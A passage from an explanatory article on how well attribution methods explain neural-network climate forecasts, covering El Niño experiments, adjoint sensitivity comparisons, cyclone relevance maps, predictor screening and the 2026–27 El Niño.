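Which index the network uses matters if the two indices stop moving together, for example because the oceans are warming at different rates. If the correlation between the indices fell to 0.5 while the physics of the rain stayed the same, the first network would keep its correlation of 0.50 with rain. The second network's correlation would fall to 0.43 and the third's to 0.25, and no one could have foreseen these drops from the original 40 winters of data.

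Dropping correlated inputs before training is one way to avoid ambiguous scores. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of South Asian low-pressure systems in which Hunt and Turner removed inputs until no pair had a correlation of 0.5 or more. In the example with two correlated indices, this method would leave only one, and a choice based on 40 winters would keep the wrong one about a fifth of the time.

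### El Niño patterns put back into a physical model

A physical model can help because it calculates its response to an edited ocean from equations, rather than extrapolating as a network does. Hui took patterns from a network's El Niño forecasts and put them back into the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical model of the tropical Pacific and the air above it. The model supplied 12,000 simulated years, including 10,000 for training. The network inputs were SST, ocean currents and the depth of the thermocline, the boundary between warm surface water and the cold water below. A deeper thermocline means more stored heat. Each of three kinds of network predicted the temperature of the eastern equatorial Pacific ten months ahead, accounting for more than 95% of its variation.

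To find the patterns, Hui introduced a method built on the average gradient outer product. It begins with the gradient at every training state. For each pair of inputs, the computer multiplies their two gradients and averages the products over all the states, which gives a large table *M*. The pattern for one ocean state *x*, compared with the average state *μ*, is then

e(x) = M^(1/2) (x − μ), scaled to length 1

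If an input raises the forecast in half of all states and lowers it in the other half, its average gradient is zero, but its average squared gradient is not. The table therefore keeps inputs whose effects cancel out in a plain average, and it also records which inputs act together.

The result differs from that of Integrated Gradients, as in the case of a forecast equal to the Pacific anomaly minus the Atlantic anomaly. When the Pacific is one degree warmer than normal and the Atlantic one degree cooler, the forecast is 2, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline correctly attributes 1 to each ocean. But (1, 1) read as a temperature pattern would mean warming both oceans equally, which doesn't change the forecast. The new method gives (0.71, −0.71), a warm Pacific with a cool Atlantic, which does raise the forecast.

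Hui scored four methods on the strongest El Niño in the test years, when the eastern Pacific was 4.45°C warmer than the model's normal. For the convolutional network, the scores were:

| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient outer product | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| SHAP, gradient version | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
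| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Sensitivity measures how much the forecast responds to a small step along the pattern, and the gradient scores 1 by definition. For the attribution score, the researchers kept only the part of the ocean anomaly that matched the pattern and checked whether it reproduced the forecast. Robustness compares the patterns for similar ocean states, and coherence measures smoothness. The near-zero attribution scores of SHAP and Integrated Gradients mean that their shares make a poor pattern to impose on an ocean, a use neither method was designed for. The shares can still add up correctly.

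Ten months before the event, the new method's pattern had a deep thermocline along the equator and a shallow one in the southeastern Pacific. The equatorial part agrees with the theory that heat builds up there before El Niño. The researchers suspect the southeastern part may be peculiar to this model. Currents made up more than half of the pattern but only weakly resembled the average currents before strong El Niños (a similarity of 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match). The network would respond strongly to currents that do not usually precede strong events.

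The researchers then changed the physical model's state in nine steps over three months and let it run freely for ten more. As they weakened the pattern that preceded the extreme El Niño, the event weakened and eventually reversed. Strengthening the pattern had little further effect. They also started from ten ordinary states and raised the pattern to its level before the extreme event. Nine runs ended between 4.33 and 4.59°C, and the tenth reached 3.16°C. The corresponding La Niña pattern produced cooling of 1.46 to 1.86°C in nine runs, compared with 2.14°C in the original event. They left out a tenth run because the calculation of its nine steps did not meet their accuracy criteria.

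To avoid impossible oceans, they chose the steps with the lowest total cost, where unusual combinations of conditions cost more. In the two-index example, the same kind of cost for raising the indices by *a* and *b* is

cost = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19

Raising the first index to 2 and the second to 1.8 incurs a penalty of 4, while raising only the first to 2 incurs a penalty of 21. This keeps the edits realistic. But if someone asks for the second index to be 2, the edit with the smallest penalty also raises the first to 1.8, and the rain increases, so a network that relied on the wrong index would pass the check.

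Some of the success in the Zebiak–Cane model may likewise come from conditions that usually accompany the pattern. Patterns from SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave less consistent results, but a simple average of ocean conditions before the strongest tenth of events, which needs no network, moved the temperature in the intended direction in every run. It was also about as effective as the new method at producing La Niña. Because the network learned from the Zebiak–Cane model, the experiment shows that it learned how that model behaves, so the southeastern Pacific pattern could pass this test and still have no counterpart in the real ocean.

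### Sensitivities of networks and of physical models

Researchers can also compare a network's gradients with the sensitivities that an adjoint model calculates from the equations of a dynamical model. They have done this mainly for weather forecasts of a few hours or days, with mixed results.

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied Xynthia, a destructive storm that struck western Europe in February 2010. They used a neural network and a physical model to calculate how the energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. The two models gave very similar patterns. According to Higgs and colleagues, the storm's strengthening in both models depended mainly on the same narrow band of moisture, though the network's patterns were smoother. The two models also responded similarly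 when Baño-Medina and colleagues scaled the patterns to the likely errors in the starting conditions and added them to the forecast, according to CW3E's 2025 notice of the same title as the paper.

The agreement is strong, but it covers only one storm. The published maps use different colour scales for the two models, so the shapes of the patterns are easier to compare than their strengths.

In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) found more problems by comparing the physical model MPAS-A with GraphCast, a neural weather model, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for the large-scale flow with networks for smaller processes. In one test, they slightly changed the west-to-east wind at a single point in the jet stream. Six hours later, both GraphCast and MPAS-A showed a response downstream, as they should.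 GraphCast also kept a strong response at the original point, although the wind should have carried it away.

Tian and colleagues worked backwards from the temperature at that point. In MPAS-A, it depended on temperatures upstream six hours earlier. In GraphCast, it was sensitive to temperature only at the point itself, and its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times that in MPAS-A. NeuralGCM had a more realistic upstream pattern, but with noise at several heights. They checked that their gradient calculations were numerically correct, so the odd features come from the networks.

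Some of the difference may still come from the reference. The MPAS-A adjoint leaves out processes too small for its grid, such as convection, and moisture affects the weather largely through these processes. This makes the tenfold gap hard to interpret, but the response stuck at one point is more clearly a fault. The two studies also used different networks, lead times and targets. Sensitivities may be smoother for wind energy over a whole bay than for temperature at a point, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

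Chen, Zhan and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training networks on the same equations that supplied the reference. They simulated the heated fluid that Lorenz-63 describes in simplified form. Four networks learned from the same 50 simulations and predicted temperature and flow in 20 others. Their average errors stayed below about 12% for 100 steps. The researchers then compared each network's sensitivities with those of the adjoint model, for the temperature of a small area 20 steps ahead:

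| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average error of the sensitivities | Average similarity of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

On average, the sensitivities of three accurate networks had an error greater than 1, which is the error of a map showing no sensitivity anywhere. The second most accurate network's sensitivities were no closer to the truth than the least accurate network's.

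The researchers also ran a perturbation test on these four networks. Each network's gradients predicted its own response well, even when its sensitivities were badly wrong. The El Niño network described at the start of this section passed the same kind of test, so that result does not show that it learned the right physics either. The evidence for its physics is that its gradients agree with known El Niño dynamics, which Chen, Zhan and colleagues call consistency and not direct validation.

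Most seasonal rainfall networks have no adjoint model of this kind. A forecast for three months ahead also depends on averages over many storms, and a sensitivity calculated for one sequence of weather may be a poor guide to those averages. Large sets of climate model runs with a warmer or cooler patch of ocean would be a better reference, but they would take much more computing time.

### Matching relevance to storms in Norway

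The last comparison uses observed weather instead of a physical model's response. Heavy rain in western Norway comes mostly from cyclones, large low-pressure storms that cross the North Atlantic and meet the mountains. In a June 2026 study, *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones*, Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski trained a network to estimate the chance of heavy rain in the region on the same day and each of the next six. Its inputs were maps of air pressure and of winds about 1.5 kilometres up. They counted a day's rain as heavy if it averaged more than 23.2 millimetres across the region, which happens on 5% of days.

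They applied LRP to 840 heavy-rain days at all seven lead times, which gave 5,880 maps. In each map, a computer marked connected areas of high relevance and matched the strongest area to a cyclone if any part of that area lay within 500 kilometres of the storm's centre. A separate tracking program had already located the storms. This fixed rule leaves less room for interpretation than judging the maps by eye, and it covers every forecast instead of an average.

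For same-day forecasts, 93% of the maps matched a cyclone. The share fell to 72% two days ahead and to between 30 and 37% at four to six days. Some decline makes sense, because many of the storms had not yet formed. The matched storms were also stronger than most and lay further west at longer lead times, as expected for storms approaching Norway. The network's skill also fell, from 0.60 for the same day to 0.11 six days ahead, on a score where 1 is perfect and a constant forecast gets 0.05.

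A match rate of about a third means little without knowing how often matches occur by chance. The maps cover very roughly 160 million square kilometres and contain 17 tracked lows on an average day. An area of relevance 1,000 kilometres wide, placed at random, would come within 500 kilometres of a low in about a quarter to a third of cases. The actual matches lay mostly over the North Atlantic. Random placement would not produce that pattern, but a network that always relied on the North Atlantic would. The researchers could test for this by matching each map to the lows of a randomly chosen day in the same season.

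The preference for strong storms has a similar problem. The researchers used the positive-only LRP rule in the convolutional layers, and this rule had performed worst in the checks with randomised networks. Pressure and wind differ most from normal near a deep low, so relevance may collect there partly because of the method. Maps from a network with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from the method.

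Two anonymous referees raised other objections on the discussion page of *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones*. One found the work interesting but had strong concerns about its framing. The other disputed the claim that earlier studies had not examined individual forecasts, because LRP always explains one forecast at a time. This referee also noticed that, at lead times of one to six days, the maps matched a cyclone more often than an early version of the storm that later brought the rain was present. The network must sometimes have relied on a different storm, and the matches do not show whether those forecasts were correct.

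The second referee's most serious objection is that Guillaume-Castel and colleagues analysed only days with heavy rain, whether or not the network had forecast it. The referee asked for separate results for correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. Suppose 100 deep lows reach the Norwegian coast, 40 of them bring heavy rain, and the network gives all 100 a high chance of it. On the 40 rainy days, the relevance could lie on a cyclone every time. Only the 60 false alarms would show that the network cannot distinguish storms that bring heavy rain from those that don't, and the match rate excludes those days.

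## What the checks add to trust in a forecast

An attribution map justifies acting on a forecast only if five claims hold: the map is faithful to the network, the highlighted driver actually affects the rain, the network responds to that driver with about the right strength, the link still holds in the coming season, and the forecast probabilities are reliable. So even if the Norwegian network's maps matched a cyclone on every rainy day, an emergency planner would not know how far to rely on its next warning.

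| Claim | What attribution and tests on the network can show | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The map is faithful | Most of it, through perturbation tests, randomised networks and problems with a known answer | Little, and accuracy scores do not help |
| The driver is real | Which driver to investigate | Physical experiments, or observations that played no part in finding it |
| Its strength is right | How much rain the network adds per degree of warming | The same figure from observations or physical models |
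| The link will hold next season | Whether this season's inputs resemble the training data | Forecasts of later years, and a physical reason for the link |
| The probabilities are reliable | Nothing | A long record of forecasts and outcomes |

Someone who is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be 59% sure that all five are true (0.9^5). Proof that the map is faithful would raise this to 66% (0.9^4).

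A forecast can be useful without meeting this standard. A network that detects El Niño from the Indian Ocean will do well as long as the Indian and Pacific Oceans keep varying together. If a network had a long enough record of reliable forecasts, users could trust it without seeing an attribution map.

Checking forecast probabilities against outcomes requires a long record. If a network gives a 60% chance of a wet season when the true frequency is 45%, it would have to issue about 44 such forecasts before the gap reached twice its standard error. For one region and one season of the year, that means at least 44 years. Pooling many regions helps less than their number suggests, because a single El Niño affects many of them at once. Attribution is worth the effort mainly because it can reveal some faults without this wait.

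### Finding a fault before it costs anything

A network that infers the date from ocean warming might do well on twenty test winters and then fail in the first strong La Niña. Its users would discover the fault only after a harvest failed or a reservoir ran dry. Attribution maps, which are quick to compute, might have shown beforehand that the network's attribution scores hardly changed between El Niño and La Niña years.

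The best example among seasonal forecasts is the strip of Atlantic water that a referee found on the maps of Galván Fraile and colleagues. Retraining the network with the strip masked reduced forecast skill only slightly.

A failed check tends to be more informative than a passed one. Suppose half of candidate networks are sound, and that a sound network gives a plausible map 90% of the time and an unsound one 70% of the time, because experts can find a reason for most ocean regions to matter. A plausible map would then raise the chance that a network is sound from 50% to 56%, while an implausible one would lower it to 25%.

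The same check is much stronger if the researchers write down the expected region, sign and lead time before they see the map. If unsound networks then pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the network is sound to 82%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but most of the gain comes from making it harder for an unsound network to pass.

Researchers usually judge plausibility after seeing the map. Higgs and colleagues warn that these judgements can be subjective and that experts may reasonably differ. The judgement also favours the model, because researchers can treat a familiar region as confirmation and an unfamiliar one as a discovery.

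### Atlantic salinity and rain in the Midwest

Salt in the Atlantic is an unfamiliar predictor of rain in the American Midwest, but there is a plausible physical reason for the link. Evaporating seawater leaves its salt behind, so a salty patch can mark a place that has been supplying moisture to the air. About 10% of the moisture that evaporates from the ocean travels over land and falls there. In *Sea Surface Salinity Provides Subseasonal Predictability for Forecasts of Opportunity* (2024), Arcodia, Barnes and colleagues tested whether a neural network could use this signal.

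The researchers trained the network on a large ensemble from a newer version of CESM. It used Atlantic salinity anomalies to predict heavy summer rain in the Midwest zero to eight weeks ahead. This is a shorter lead than a seasonal forecast, although earlier research had found salinity useful one season ahead. The researchers then selected the forecasts that were confident and correct, and used several attribution methods to map the parts of the tropical and North Atlantic that mattered most.

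They also used a separate program and observation-based data to trace the moisture that fell on the Midwest back to where it had evaporated, a step that most attribution studies leave out. They conclude that the two results complement each other and reveal robust and physically meaningful sources of predictability.

The moisture tracking provides evidence independent of both the network and the climate model used to train it. This evidence is weaker if the map of moisture sources and the map of relevance could easily have agreed by chance. For example, if the moisture sources cover half of the ocean area in the input, a patch of relevance placed at random will land on them half the time. Using several attribution methods does not provide several independent pieces of evidence, because they all explain the same network.

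The sign of the effect would be a stricter test. If evaporation is the mechanism, saltier water in the source region should raise the forecast chance of heavy rain. If the network forecast more rain after fresher water, that would contradict this mechanism, but a researcher could still explain the result another way. Rain over the ocean, rivers and currents also change salinity, so a fresh patch could be the trace of a storm track that later shifted towards the Midwest. Agreement with the sign is much weaker evidence if the mechanism was chosen to fit it than if the mechanism was chosen beforehand.

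The network may also be using salinity as a proxy for wind, because the winds that make the surface saltier by increasing evaporation also cool the sea and move moisture. Training one network on salinity, another on SST and a third on both would show whether salinity improves the forecast. Testing the link on real summers is harder because satellites have measured surface salinity only since about 2010, and earlier records rely on scattered measurements from ships, buoys and floats.

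The maps also cover only correct forecasts, so they cannot show whether salinity in the same regions drove the confident forecasts that failed.

### How many networks have failed a check

If attribution checks work, they should sometimes lead researchers to reject a seasonal forecasting network. But the number of published rejections is a poor measure of how well the checks work, because researchers have good reasons to repair a faulty network or drop it without reporting it. Galván Fraile and colleagues repaired theirs, and outsiders can see the original fault only because the journal publishes its referees' comments.

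Suppose a hundred teams check their networks and twenty find a serious fault. If all twenty fix the fault or abandon the project, no published study will report a failed check. The same would be true if the check were so lenient that every network passed, so a reader of the published studies could not tell the two situations apart.

The missing information is how many checks researchers ran and what they had agreed to count as failure. Medical researchers face a similar problem with unpublished trials, and many journals now require them to register a trial before it starts. Climate researchers could do the same on a small scale by posting the expected regions and signs, with a date, before they compute any maps. A team could also train several networks on data with a planted shortcut, mix their maps with those of normal networks, and ask experts to pick out the faulty ones. The share that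 the experts missed would replace the invented 70% in the example above.

### Accepted predictors that failed

Seasonal forecasters had trouble with plausible predictors long before they used neural networks. When the rainfall record is short and there are hundreds of possible indices, some index will appear to predict the rain by chance.

If a forecaster compares 40 years of rainfall with 50 series of random numbers, the best series will typically have a correlation of about 0.38 with the rain. The forecaster might then test a regression on this series by cross-validation, forecasting each year from a fit to the other 39. The squared error will be about 10% smaller than that of a forecast based on the long-term average, so the random numbers will seem to have skill. In new years, the regression's squared error will be about 14% larger than that of the long-term average forecast.

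The test fails because the forecaster used all 40 years to choose the series, and leaving a year out afterwards doesn't undo that choice. *Artificial Skill due to Predictor Screening* (DelSole and Shukla, 2009) demonstrates the effect with random numbers and argues that it probably affected several published forecasting methods, including operational forecasts of the Indian monsoon.

The mistake of selecting predictors with data that include the test years still occurs with machine learning. *Applications of machine learning to predict seasonal precipitation for East Africa* (Scheuerer, Heinrich-Mertsching and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 study by Deman and colleagues of the March-to-May rains in the Horn of Africa. In that study, machine learning models matched SEAS5, the European dynamical model, only when the predictors were selected this way.

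A seasonal forecast can be wrong even when many of its predictors have plausible physical links to rainfall, as India's monsoon forecast was in 2002. From 1988, the India Meteorological Department used a regression with 16 predictors, including El Niño, snow cover in the Himalayas and Eurasia, and high-altitude winds. Researchers had proposed a physical link to the monsoon for many of them. For 2002, the regression predicted 101% of average rainfall, but the country received 81%, with an especially dry July. The department introduced models with fewer predictors the following year.

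The regression's apparent success until then did not show whether it could predict a drought, because India had no nationwide drought from 1988 to 2001. Forecasting a normal monsoon every year would have produced a similar record.

A single miss does not prove that any of the 16 links was false. Some may have been real but weak, and some may have changed over the decades. But an attribution map for this model would have been reassuring in early 2002, because it would have correctly divided the forecast among predictors that experts accepted, and the forecast was still wrong by 20 percentage points.

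Attribution can even add to the screening problem. A team may train a network, find an implausible region on its attribution map, remove that region from the inputs, retrain, and repeat until both the map and the test score look good. Each round uses the test years again to choose a model. A fair score then requires years that nobody has looked at, and in seasonal forecasting the only such years may be future ones.

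### Models simple enough to read

A regression on a few named indices, like the Yangtze model, needs no attribution method because its coefficients are already a faithful explanation. Scheuerer and colleagues built such regressions for the Greater Horn of Africa, which has 11 countries and nearly 400 million people, and where most workers depend on rain-fed farming. Forecasters there meet three times a year at a regional climate forum to issue an outlook for the coming rainy season.

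The regressions start from 14 indices of ocean temperature and wind, such as Niño3.4 and the Indian Ocean Dipole, which compares sea surface temperatures in the western and eastern tropical Indian Ocean. They can also use the calendar year and the latest monthly changes in Niño3.4 and the dipole. The researchers reduced each season's rainfall map to a few main patterns, then predicted the strength of each pattern with LASSO, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero. The resulting map shows the chances of a dry, normal and wet season at each point.

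They scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score:

score = (p_dry − o_dry)² + (p_normal − o_normal)² + (p_wet − o_wet)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the other two. Lower scores are better. A forecast of one third for each category always scores 0.67. A confident forecast of 80% wet, 15% normal and 5% dry scores 0.07 if the season is wet and 1.57 if it is dry. If the three outcomes are equally likely, that confident forecast scores 1.00 on average, much worse than the 0.67 from forecasting one third for each.

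The test covered 1993 to 2020. To avoid the screening error, the researchers left out one year at a time and repeated every step without it, including the selection of indices.

| Season | Regression, compared with equal chances | SEAS5, compared with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| March–May | about the same | worse |
| June–September | about the same | worse |
| October–December | better | better, by a wider margin |

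In the two seasons with little predictability, SEAS5's forecasts were overconfident. The regression did better mostly because shrinking its coefficients kept its forecasts close to equal chances. Such forecasts correctly reflect the low predictability but are of no use to a farmer. From October to December, when the oceans have a stronger influence, SEAS5 clearly did better.

Added flexibility did not help the regression. When the researchers replaced the chosen indices with patterns that a computer extracted from ocean data, the regression performed about as well, but the patterns revealed no new source of predictability. The researchers also let the effect of one index depend on the state of another, so that the Indian Ocean could matter more during El Niño, for example. This lowered the skill in October to December. Learning such interactions is the main advantage a neural network has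 over a regression, but with about 40 years of observed rainfall, the errors in estimating them outweighed the benefit. This limit applies less to networks trained on thousands of simulated years.

Readable coefficients make it easy to see why a forecast went wrong. For late 2019, the regression forecast a wet season but gave it much lower odds than SEAS5 did, and nearly the whole region was wet. The Indian Ocean Dipole had favoured rain, but a Pacific index was close to neutral and a wind index favoured dry conditions. For late 2008, the Dipole again favoured rain and so did the regression, but most of the region was drier than usual. Scheuerer and colleagues note that the known drivers favoured the wrong outcome that year.

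The 2008 forecast failed like the western United States forecast of 2016, but in 2008 there was no doubt that the explanation was faithful. The regression relied on a real driver, with the sign that physics suggests, and its forecast was still wrong. Confirming that an attribution map is faithful does not reduce the other sources of error.

Even a regression must be read with care. When the researchers trained theirs on rainfall data from 1950 instead of 1981, it also gave weight to other indices, including the latest change in Niño3.4. The longer record did not improve the forecasts, so the coefficients alone are not enough to tell which version is closer to the truth. The selected indices could also change depending on which year was left out, so the researchers fitted one more model to all the years for interpretation. That model is not exactly the same as any of the 28 whose forecasts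 were scored. Correlated drivers are also a problem because LASSO tends to keep one index from a group of similar ones and drop the rest.

The regression makes shortcuts easier to see than a network does. The calendar year is a separate input with its own coefficient, so anyone can see how much of a wet forecast comes from a trend towards wetter seasons. A network given ocean maps could use the same trend without any input labelled as the year.

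A fair comparison would give a network and an interpretable regression the same years and the same rules for choosing inputs. If the network forecasts no better, there is little reason to accept the extra uncertainty about how it works. If it is clearly better, attribution can help explain why, and the regression is a useful reference for the sign and strength of each driver's effect.

### The El Niño of 2026–27

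The present El Niño tests any learned link because it may take the ocean outside the range of past observations. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), issued on 12 November, gives a chance of about 60% that the event will exceed every El Niño since 1950 in both October to December and November to January. A month earlier, the chance for October to December was 83%, according to NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Conditions and Alerts* (2026).

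WMO already ranks the event first. The US odds refer to a three-month average of a relative index, which removes much of the general warming by comparing the Niño3.4 region with the rest of the tropics. An El Niño in a hot world has to be stronger to set a record by that measure. *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño* (Dixon, 2026) reports that WMO expects the central and eastern equatorial Pacific to average 3.6°C above normal from December to February.

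The official figures for three parts of the Pacific, listed from west to east, show how unevenly the warmth is spread:

| SST anomaly (°C) | 8 October | 12 November | 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niño3.4, east-central Pacific | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Niño3, eastern Pacific | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Niño1+2, off South America | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Farther west, in the Niño4 region, the anomaly was only 0.3°C in the latest weekly figures from the Climate Prediction Center. Whether the event falls outside the range of a network's training data therefore depends on the network's inputs. A network that receives only Niño3.4 gets a value of 2.4°C, which earlier strong events also reached. The whole ocean map combines extreme heat in the far east with near-normal water farther west and warmth in most other oceans, and this combination has no close match in the record.

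Different models also extrapolate in different ways. Suppose one degree of Pacific warmth adds 20 millimetres of rain, and the strongest event in the training data was 2.5°C, which added 50 millimetres. At 3.6°C, a linear regression forecasts 72 millimetres. A network of max(0, *x*) nodes forecasts the same amount if it has learned the same slope and its response doesn't bend between 2.5°C and 3.6°C. A random forest cannot forecast beyond the range of its training data, so it stays near 50. If the real effect levels off at 60 millimetres, all three forecasts are wrong, yet an attribution method would still credit the Pacific with the correct sign in each model.

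Training on simulations may help here. CESM's El Niño events are too strong, which is a drawback in ordinary years, but they expose a network to more extreme ocean conditions during training. Forecasters could check whether the simulations include maps that resemble the present one in both strength and position. They could also run the network on the current map while scaling the Pacific anomaly from zero to its full value in small steps, then compare the resulting curve with runs of a dynamical model. A sudden bend or flat stretch at anomalies beyond the old record would be a warning that an attribution map alone would not give.

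In SEI's article, Mason calls it dangerously simplistic to treat the El Niños of 1997–98 or 2015–16 as an accurate indicator of what will happen this time. One reason is that weather patterns respond more to changes in a hot ocean than in a cooler one, and this time the other oceans are hot too.

For India's 2026 monsoon, the India Meteorological Department forecast 90% of average rainfall and a 60% chance of a deficient season (Sangomla, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*, 2026). The June-to-September total was 12.6% below average, the lowest in more than a decade (Business Standard, *El Nino impact*, 2026). In one week in mid-July, the deficit reached 51.1% (Hindustan Times, *Southwest monsoon ends with 12.6% deficit, fourth-lowest rainfall since 2001*, 2026).

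The forecast had the right direction, and El Niño is a well-known cause of weak monsoons. But the drought was not a record despite the record El Niño, and in 2002 a much weaker El Niño came with a deficit of 19%. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the present El Niño became exceptionally strong only between August and October. Chance and the state of the Indian Ocean may explain more of it. A model that scaled the rainfall deficit with the strength of El Niño would have used the right driver and predicted the right direction, but it would have forecast a far worse monsoon than occurred.

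In East Africa, whether El Niño brings more or less rain can depend on the time of year. Rainfall from June to mid-August was less than 60% of normal in parts of Uganda and Kenya, according to the regional food security working group's *El Nino Special Report* (FSNWG, 2026). Yet in August the region's forecasters predicted a wet October to December, Xinhua's *East Africa forecasts above-average rainfall amid El Nino* (2026) reports. They named 1997 and 2023 as similar years but told users to rely on the forecast itself. By mid-October, Ugandans were asking where the El Niño rains were. In allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), government meteorologist William George Omony explained that El Niño tends to suppress the country's rain from June to September before the pattern changes later in the year.

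A network that covers both seasons therefore has to predict a dry July and a wet November from the same warm Pacific. Only an attribution map with signed scores could show whether it uses the warmth this way.

The size of the response is also uncertain. Eunice Koech, a climate modeller at the regional forecasting centre, told the same meeting that a strong El Niño does not imply extremely high rainfall, partly because the Indian Ocean also matters. In mid-November, Kenya was still preparing for heavier rain than usual, according to ABC News' *Kenyans brace for heavy El Niño rains* (2026). The season runs to the end of December, so the final totals are not yet known. WMO's *El Niño impacts Greater Horn of Africa* (2026) warns that excessive rain could destroy crops and spread disease, so it is important for a forecast to get the amount of rain right as well as the direction of the change.
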